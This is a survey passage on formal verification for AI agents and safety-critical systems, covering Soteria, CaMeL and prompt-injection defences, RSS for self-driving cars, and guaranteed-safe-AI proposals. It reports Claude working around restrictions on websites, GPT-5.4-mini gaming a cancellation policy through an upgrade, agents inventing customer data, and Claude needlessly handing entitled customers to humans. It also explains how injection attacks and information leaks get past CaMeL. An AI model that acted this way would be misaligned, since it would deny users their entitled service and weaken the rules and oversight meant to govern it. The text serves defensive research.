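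Testing can catch many such mismatches. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython functions into Lean line by line. They compared each copy with the original on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proof, and a second agent reviewed the result. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of these bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Formal models can therefore follow real code closely if somebody tests them against it. But tests cover only the inputs they use, so the link between model and code is weaker than the proofs that rest on it.

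### True theorems that miss the point

Even with a perfect model, the AI may translate the requirement wrongly. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for this error in mathematics by altering correct reasoning steps to make them false, then asking eight AI systems to translate both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if Lean accepts a proof of the translation, the system must have changed the step's meaning. The researchers call this silent correction.

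One false step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct result is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. A system called Kimina translated the numbers correctly but declared x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number gives 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9. Anything follows logically from an impossible premise, so Lean accepts a proof that the result is 51. When Kimina translated the original step, with 45, it correctly declared x a real number.

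The same thing can happen in software. Suppose a specification states that a function returns the right answer whenever its input is both above 10 and below 5. Every function satisfies it, including one that always returns the wrong answer. The checker accepts the proof because the theorem is true.

All four systems trained specifically for translation often made silent corrections, and the ones that translated correct steps best made them most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made them much less often. Better general models may reduce the problem further, but the test can only prove that a translation is wrong. It misses translations that change what a statement is about without changing whether it is true.

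Tolmach and Klaus describe two other studies with similar results. In one, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well-formed statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In the other, AI-written specifications for Rust programs left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. Language models that judged the specifications missed a quarter of these failures, so a second AI can't replace an independent check.

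### Where a trustworthy specification comes from

The large proofs of 2026 mostly avoided this risk because the AI did not have to invent the claim. Anthropic's no-crash theorems came from existing tests, the zlib proof used a published standard, and experts chose the properties for Signal. Anthropic also had Claude write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and a program confirmed that the theorem matched the version already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library.

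Leip argues that the parts people still have to trust are manageable. The proof checker and the model of the processor serve many programs, so the effort they require is shared, and the statement about each program is much shorter than its proof. This argument works well for general properties such as "no crash". A property specific to one program's purpose needs its own statement, which can be long. In the tasks of Yang and colleagues, the specification averaged 496 lines and the proof 50, although tasks from the same system share much of their specification.

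A short statement can also be too weak. The website kirancodes.me discusses lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that, for any data under a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this equation without compressing anything. The equation also doesn't specify what should happen when someone opens a damaged or malicious file, because compress may never produce such a file.

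AI has made proofs easy enough to try on ordinary software, but people still have to decide what the software should do and where it will run. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before an AI can prove the queue correct, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations can be interrupted halfway, and what happens if the computer runs out of memory.

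## AI agents that act through checked tool calls

Amazon's AgentCore puts a guard between the language model and its tools. The guard checks each tool call separately against formal rules, while the model itself remains unverified. Written instructions to the model cannot replace a guard. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

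Two research systems do more than check single calls. Soteria checks whole sequences of calls against formal rules, and CaMeL stops untrusted text from determining which calls the agent makes. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a guard that refuses everything as "trivially safe but useless", so evaluations of such systems must measure both the violations they prevent and the tasks they still complete.

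### Rules about a sequence of calls

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of rules. A tool contract sets a precondition and a postcondition for a single call, like those in Airbus's unit proofs. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy specification applies to the trace, the record of all calls so far with their inputs and results.

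One airline policy requires the agent to confirm, before it cancels a reservation, that the customer has not already flown part of it. As a rule over traces, this becomes:

for every call c to Cancel, there is a call d to No-Flown such that d ≺ c, reservation(d) = reservation(c) and result(d) = true

where d ≺ c means that d came before c. The table applies the rule to a proposal to cancel reservation A.

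| Calls so far | May the agent cancel A? |
|---|---|
| Look up A | no, because it has not checked A |
| Look up A, check A: nothing flown | yes |
| Look up A, check B: nothing flown | no, because the check concerned B |
| Look up A, check A: one flight flown | no |

The proposed call is the same in every row, so a guard that looked only at that call could not tell the cases apart.

Rules can also specify where a value must come from. For instance, a refund amount must depend on the result of an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent cannot invent a figure. The rule requires only that dependence, so a plan that looked up the price and doubled it would still comply.

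A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's policy document. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add missing rules. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 rules for an airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for work with files and other office tools.

### Checking the plan

Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria has the model write a plan in a small, purpose-built language. The plan is a set of stages. Conditions decide which path to take out of each stage, and each path has at most one action. In one example, the plan is to look up a reservation and calculate the hours since booking, then cancel if the result is 24 or less and refuse otherwise.

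Soteria translates the plan into claims for Dafny, a program verifier that uses the SMT solver Z3. Dafny checks three things:

- Every call satisfies its tool's precondition.
- The plan cannot get stuck. If Σ is what the plan knows at some stage, and g₁ to gₙ are the conditions on the paths out of it, then Σ must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The conditions "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case. With "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would get stuck at exactly 24 hours.
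- Every path obeys the policy rules. For this, Dafny keeps an imaginary log of the calls on each path.

The example plan fails the last check because, on the path that cancels, the log contains a call to Cancel but none to No-Flown. Soteria reports the failed rule to the model, which revises the plan, with up to eight retries.

Plans are not allowed to contain loops, so Dafny can check every path through them. The check also covers every result a tool might return, provided that the tools satisfy their contracts, which is the proof's environment assumption.

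Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations. A larger plan can use a sub-plan like a tool, relying only on the sub-plan's contract. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

### Enforcement while the agent works

An agent may depart from a verified plan, because a separate call to the language model decides what to do at each step. Some plans also still fail a check when the retries run out. Soteria therefore has a monitor that adds each proposed tool call to the actual trace, tests the rules and blocks the call if it would break one. This check needs no solver, because there is only one trace to examine, and it takes negligible time.

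If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent can then make the check and try again, using the plan to see which steps remain. If a tool returns something that violates its postcondition, Soteria stops the task, because the reasoning about the plan relied on that postcondition.

A monitor can block an action, but it cannot make the agent take one later. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Writing the file does not yet break the rule, so the monitor has no violation to block. Checking the plan in advance helps because Dafny can verify that every path to a finished task includes reading the file back.

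### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models and compared it with three other guards and with no guard. Soteria had no violations. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed.

| Model and tasks | No guard | No guard, without violations | Best other guard, without violations | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
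| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 53.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, files and documents | 30.2 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, files and documents | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 |

In customer service, Soteria increased the number of completed tasks, partly because a plan specifies the next step when the model would otherwise hesitate. Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 handed 23 of the shop's customers to a human instead of making the change they were entitled to. On tasks involving files and documents, Claude completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it, if violations are ignored.

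The absence of violations is less surprising given that the monitor enforces the same rules the evaluation uses to count them. The team also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Soteria's lead over other guards is also uncertain. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the rival guard AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan at every turn. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a guard.

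In one airline task, an agent could obey the rules and still defeat their purpose. The policy allows customers to cancel business-class reservations. Without a guard, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, and the benchmark gave it full marks. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. Soteria's monitor would have blocked that run because the agent never checked for flown flights. But the formal rule requires only that an earlier lookup showed business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and checked for flown flights would satisfy both of Soteria's rules on cancellation.

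### Keeping planted instructions out of the plan

Soteria's rules describe the correct procedure for an action, regardless of who asked for it. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by separating the model that plans from the model that reads such content.

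Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL handles such a request:

1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to the colleague.
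2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a security policy.

If the notes contain a planted instruction to send them to a stranger, it may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot send anything. The program contains only one sending step, and the user specified its recipient. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only paths already in the program.

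Planted text can still make the summary false or influence which of the program's existing branches runs. It can also cause a leak if the program sends the quarantined model's answer to an outsider. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a machine-checked example in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. The security policies are meant to stop this, for instance by refusing to send anything derived from private data to anyone not allowed to read it. But people write these policies separately for each tool, and according to *SPA* (2026), the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete.

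The trusted base of such designs also includes more than the interpreter. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists the user, the planning model and the programs behind the tools as trusted.

### How many tasks CaMeL loses

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival to CaMeL, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's software to run this test, so CaMeL's own developers might have obtained a better result.

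Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, tested CaMeL with five models in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to others. They set no security policies, so the figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. The average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

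The benefit also depends on the model. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test, while 36.1% of attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model tested.

CaMeL loses tasks partly because the planning model has to write the whole program before any tool returns a result, so it has to predict details such as the format of a tool's output. Planning ahead is manageable on AgentDojo, where *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) counts an average of 4.9 tool calls per plan and describes the possible states as bounded and enumerable. It is much harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen.

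Security policies can further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

### Gaps between agents and between branches

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the handoff of work from one agent to another. Each agent kept untrusted data away from its own planning model, but the coordinating agent could put such data into a message to a second agent, whose planning model treated the message as a user request. KRACK exploited a similar gap between the proofs about WPA2. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap in CaMeL by sending instructions and data through separate channels, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction derived from a tool's output, and no attack in their test succeeded after that.

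Another gap concerns how CaMeL tracks secrets. Garby and colleagues point out that it has no theorem showing that its tracking is sound, and they adapt a classic example of what can go wrong. In the following version, the bank balance is secret:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > limit:  tmp = False
if tmp:              rich = False
if rich:             send a message
```

Suppose the balance is above the limit. The third line sets tmp to False, and CaMeL marks tmp as secret because the change depended on the balance. The program then skips the change to rich in the fourth line, so rich stays True and CaMeL never marks it. The message goes out and reveals that the balance is above the limit. If the balance is lower, rich becomes False and no message goes out. CaMeL misses the leak because it only tracks changes the program makes, and here the program reveals the secret by leaving rich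 unchanged.

An outsider cannot plant this code, because the planning model writes the program without seeing untrusted text. The leak therefore matters mainly if the planning model makes a mistake or is itself hostile.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs, written in Lean, about its interpreter. The proofs cover every program in the interpreter's language, including those a model writes while the agent is running. An agent built this way completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without its policies, and two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded.

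*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's code before it runs. The agent writes in a restricted form of the programming language Scala, which wraps secret data in a special type. Code may compute with the wrapped data only through functions that cannot write files, use the network or have any other outside effect. The compiler checks every branch, including those that a particular run would skip, and rejects programs that break this rule. In the paper's tests, agents could write such code without a significant loss in task performance. The guarantee depends on the compiler, the library that provides the tools and the software that runs the code.

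### Translating requirements into formal rules

All these guards need rules, but most organisations write theirs in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, and identified translating such rules into formal ones as the bottleneck.

Their main evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating problem descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning. GPT-4o, working without examples, produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%. Suppose the description requires a delivery firm to bring ten parcels to a depot, and the translation lists only nine. The translation is still valid PDDL, and a planner can prove that its plan meets the stated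 goal even though the plan leaves the tenth parcel behind.

GPT-4o is an old model, and results vary with the task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on translating video game testers' goals, and each was correct in over 92% of cases. That task is narrower, so the results don't show how much models have improved. Neither study tested rules over traces like Soteria's, some of which its developers had to correct by hand. Even an error rate of a few percent matters for a guard, because the guard applies a wrong rule to every task.

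Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the translation figures "Very Low", their lowest rating, because the figures come from a single benchmark. Seven of the review's nine main claims have this rating. The review is also incomplete. When the team repeated its search in September, it found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. The study used 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It compared a plain agent, an agent with a planner and a verifier, and a version of the second agent whose verifier also had the company's rules. It ran each combination three times, for 2,970 attempts in total.

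The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, not a formal guard. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of attempts with a verifier. The 94% figure applies to GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks and counts individual proposals, whereas a single violation makes a whole task unsafe. If an agent tried ten forbidden actions and the verifier had a 94% chance of catching each, at least one would get through in about 46% of tasks (1 − 0.94¹⁰).

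The study's own results do not show that the verifier reduced safe completion.

| Model and tasks | Completed safely, plain agent | Completed safely, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was close to zero without a verifier, and it stayed the same or rose slightly with one. The models were also weak at the tasks themselves. With a verifier, they completed 21.3% of attempts with no rejections or technical errors, and 18.7% of attempts with rejections but no technical errors. The verifier more clearly increased computation, as agents with one processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the plain agent.

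Most violations on the shop tasks involved invented data. In one case, a customer hesitated to give identifying details, so the plain agent entered the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted them and opened an account. A program that records the source of each value can tell where a name came from, which a language model reading the proposed call cannot do reliably. Sah and colleagues recommend such a check, and Soteria's rules on the origin of values can already express one.

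Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low" and know of no independent study that has reproduced its figures. They cite two other preprints with a similar gap between completing tasks and completing them safely. In one, which did not test a guard that blocks actions, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while obeying all safety rules. In the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

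Their review also reports a contrary result. A system called Agent-C uses an SMT solver to steer the model, as it writes a tool call, towards one that the rules permit. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Like Soteria, Agent-C gives the model a permitted way to continue, whereas the verifier in the study by Sah and colleagues only rejected the proposal and left the model to find another.

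## Self-driving cars and proposals to prove AI safe in the physical world

A guard on an AI agent's tool calls works inside a computer, where it can record every call exactly. Trains run on fenced track under one operator's rules, but a self-driving car shares an open road with people its makers don't control. In 2017, three engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, still proposed driving rules that come with a proof. Other researchers have since proposed proving far more, including that powerful AI systems will not harm people.

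### Thirty billion miles

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, explain why test drives can't prove a self-driving car safe. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they think society will demand a rate of one per billion hours from machines. Testing for that rate would take at least a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph. A car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours would have a 37% chance of finishing the test without any, so the test could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect car. The test would also have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

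A proof can't promise that a car will never be in an accident, either. If a car is in the middle lane of a busy motorway with vehicles on every side, nothing it does can stop one of them from swerving into it. Avoiding such positions altogether would mean staying in the parking lot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore chose a weaker specification, which is that the car never causes an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), translates the legal duty of care into five rules:

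- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

### The minimum following distance

For the first rule, the worst case is that the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still reacting. RSS defines the smallest safe gap between them as

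d<sub>min</sub> = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)² / 2b<sub>min</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>² / 2b<sub>max</sub>

or zero if the result is negative. Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b<sub>min</sub>. The front car brakes by at most b<sub>max</sub>. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's stopping distance.

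Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a is 3 m/s². The rear car can brake by at least 4 m/s² and the front car by at most 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 metres before it starts braking and another 124.0 metres while braking. The front car can stop in 56.3 metres, so the gap has to be at least about 83 metres.

If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², its braking distance grows to 165.4 metres and the safe gap to about 125 metres. A car that kept the 83-metre gap calculated for braking at 4 m/s² would, in the worst case, hit the stationary front car at 57 km/h.

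### Why the rule prevents rear-end collisions

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d<sub>min</sub>. The rear car must then keep its acceleration within the limit during the response time, and afterwards brake at a rate of at least b<sub>min</sub> until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the situation is dangerous.

The proof is an induction over time, much like the invariant argument for the toy railway. The gap is safe when the car first sets off. Before any collision, the gap would have to shrink to d<sub>min</sub>, which the formula defines so that the car still has enough room to stop. The car therefore reaches either a safe gap or a standstill without a collision, and the argument repeats from there.

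The self-driving car works out its response to each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit, so computation grows with the number of vehicles rather than with the number of ways they could all move. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules carefully. If a rule also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

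*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked version of this proof for movement along the lane. It uses KeYmaera X, the prover also used for the ACAS X safe regions. The result also applies to Python code that the researchers compiled from the model and tested in simulation.

### Assumptions about other drivers

The proof no longer applies if the car in front brakes harder than b<sub>max</sub>, and the car behind cannot determine how hard another vehicle can brake. A higher b<sub>max</sub> makes the assumption safer but requires a larger gap. If b<sub>max</sub> were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example would grow to 139 metres. Even 83 metres is 2.8 seconds of travel, more than the two seconds that drivers commonly learn to leave, so other cars may well move into the gap.

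Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers. The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of foreseeable behaviour by other road users that a safety model has to consider, such as how hard a car in front may brake, but it does not set the values. Two manufacturers can therefore follow the standard and still keep different distances.

The right values also change with the weather. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that limits fixed at design time are either unsafe or too cautious, because braking ability and road friction vary so much. In the example, losing 1 m/s² of braking on a wet road adds about 41 metres to the safe gap. *VLM-CASE* proposes adapting the safety margins with the help of an AI model that interprets images. If that model mistakes ice for a wet road, the car will compute the wrong distance, so the model becomes part of the trusted base.

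### What the car fails to see

The formula also takes the gap and the speeds as given. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that nobody can guarantee the first rule if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead. As with pedestrians, there is no formula for which images show a vehicle, so nobody can prove that the car will detect it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a statistical argument for perception. At least two separate systems detect each object, for example a camera and a radar. If each misses something dangerous once in about 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours. Checking the systems' individual rates takes on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving, which a company can collect.

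But independence is a strong assumption. If heavy snow blinds both systems once in a million hours, the combined failure rate is a thousand times the target, no matter how reliable each system is in clear weather. Confirming that such joint failures are rare enough would again take far more than 100,000 hours.

### How researchers use RSS now

RSS is now a common benchmark in research on automated driving. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls it widely adopted but intentionally conservative, and uses it to generate difficult test situations. It compares the RSS distance with the minimum distance physically needed if cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can. For two cars with the same speed and the same brakes, that minimum is zero. In many situations between zero and 83 metres, a collision is therefore still avoidable even though RSS classes the distance as dangerous, which makes these situations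 useful tests of a car's software.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. A slow network connection lengthens the response time. In the paper's example, an extra tenth of a second would widen the safe gap from 83 to 89 metres. Neither study measures how well the rules protect people on public roads.

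### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees for AI systems in general. The co-authors include Wing, Seshia and Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. They propose three components, which correspond closely to the parts of E, M ⊨ P:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
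- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not.

RSS is a small example. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking, its specification is that the car causes no collision, and its induction argument serves as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to settings where nobody can write the world model by hand. They rank the ways of building such a model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

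| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |

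"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks specifications. Level 3 covers handwritten rules for limited properties, including RSS and the specifications used in most successful proofs about software. A Level 7 specification would contain everything people might want in every situation, and nobody has written anything close to that.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call mathematical proofs of safety the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality. In their plan, secure hardware would act only after checking a proof. Graphics processors would not run uncertified programs, and drones would not fly and DNA synthesis machines would not start without a proof of safety. A machine can check a proof with little computation even if a hostile AI wrote it, and no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. But every such proof is about a model of the hardware,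 and an attacker can sometimes do things the model rules out, as in row-hammer attacks, which change bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows.

### The change of course at Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple also started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was for advanced AI to work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that would let through only actions with a mathematical guarantee. Nine teams were developing methods for such guarantees in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes.

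That November ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, and moved its £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. Ammann, the programme's new director, adds in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

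ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It lists eight new projects that share £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Its funding page calls for software with machine-checked proofs under explicit assumptions about the attacker, and a separate team will then attack each system. Energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems remain a later goal, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

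ARIA's shift away from physical systems is weak evidence against the original idea, because it was not prompted by a failed attempt to model them. But the programme will no longer test that idea on the scale it had planned. The new projects are more like seL4 and the AI-written proofs of 2026 than a proof about a power grid.

### Missing rules and missing data

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules for a prover to use. Even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the initial conditions. To prove that a new drug will poison no one, for instance, researchers would need rules for its reactions with everything in the human body and data on what is in the bodies of the people who take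 it.

Supporters have a reasonable answer about the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues consider today's best theories completely accurate within certain domains, including everything contemporary AI systems do. But they expect that deriving a usable model from those laws will take an immense amount of computation. They also concede that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe. They therefore largely accept Dickson's point about initial conditions and propose to include the uncertainty in the model.

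Supporters also reply that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify the world as they find it. Bridge engineers, for example, choose shapes whose behavior they can calculate, use materials they have tested and add a margin for error, so they don't need a complete model of the river. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

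This answers the objection for things people build. However, the rules for bridges were written for engineers who want the bridge to stand. A hostile AI could look for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses, and a proof that the design follows the rules would not reveal the problem. Engineers also cannot redesign the human body, an ecosystem or an economy to make proofs about them easier.

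Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system against all of them, as RSS does when it allows the front car any braking up to b<sub>max</sub>. Choosing the set is difficult. No car on a motorway can be proved safe against drivers who swerve without warning, but a proof that leaves those drivers out doesn't cover the crashes they could cause.

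### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, is not against formal verification but thinks its supporters overstate what it can do. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see the effort go directly into working out what could go wrong.

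Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. Its errors can also enter the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, this comes to only 37% with ε = 0.001, but 99.9% with ε = 0.000001. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the value of ε, which the proof does not supply.

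Measuring ε is hard because a new AI may do things the old one never did. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this argument about driving simulators. A simulator may predict one car's accident rate almost perfectly, but it may be wrong about how human drivers react if a new version of the software occasionally makes an odd move that confuses them. The simulator's accuracy with the old software would not reveal this error, because the old software never made that move.

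Recent work on learned world models has not removed the difficulty. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that such a model is safe to rely on, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is a research proposal for agents that learn a predictive model together with a symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods that measure the error between the two but does not offer a finished system.

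Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI could carry out a complicated plan against humanity only if the world were predictable enough for such plans to work, in which case an accurate enough world model must be possible. But a world model used for a safety proof has to cover every plan that might work, while the AI needs only one that does.

Stating assumptions openly still makes them easier to correct. If RSS's number for the front car's braking is wrong, investigators can find it and change it, which would be harder if the assumption were implicit in a neural network. The reply therefore supports the claim that world models make safety arguments easier to check, but not the stronger claim that they can guarantee safety in an open world.

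### The DNA synthesis machine

The disagreement is sharpest over DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro write that their infrastructure would make only DNA designs that are "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Supporters also propose a more modest version, in which the machine makes only sequences that a regulator has approved and digitally signed. The proof must then show that the machine never starts without a valid signature. This is an access rule, like those that Zelkova and Cedar analyse, and it requires no theory of biology. It could stop someone from ordering a known virus, provided that nobody can tamper with the machine.

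This version is realistic because it drops the original claim. The theorem shows only that the regulator approved the sequence. Biologists still have to judge whether the sequence is harmless, and they may be wrong.

### Checking actions instead of the model

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that language models are too large to verify, but neither proposal depends on verifying them. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check the AI's outputs without explaining how the AI works. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the most powerful verified systems to be ordinary programs written by an AI, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify.

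Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary programs can match machine learning at the tasks it does best. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that limiting AI to writing such tools would not last, because someone would soon turn a tool into an agent with a trivial loop that asks it which action to take next and sends the answers to a robot.

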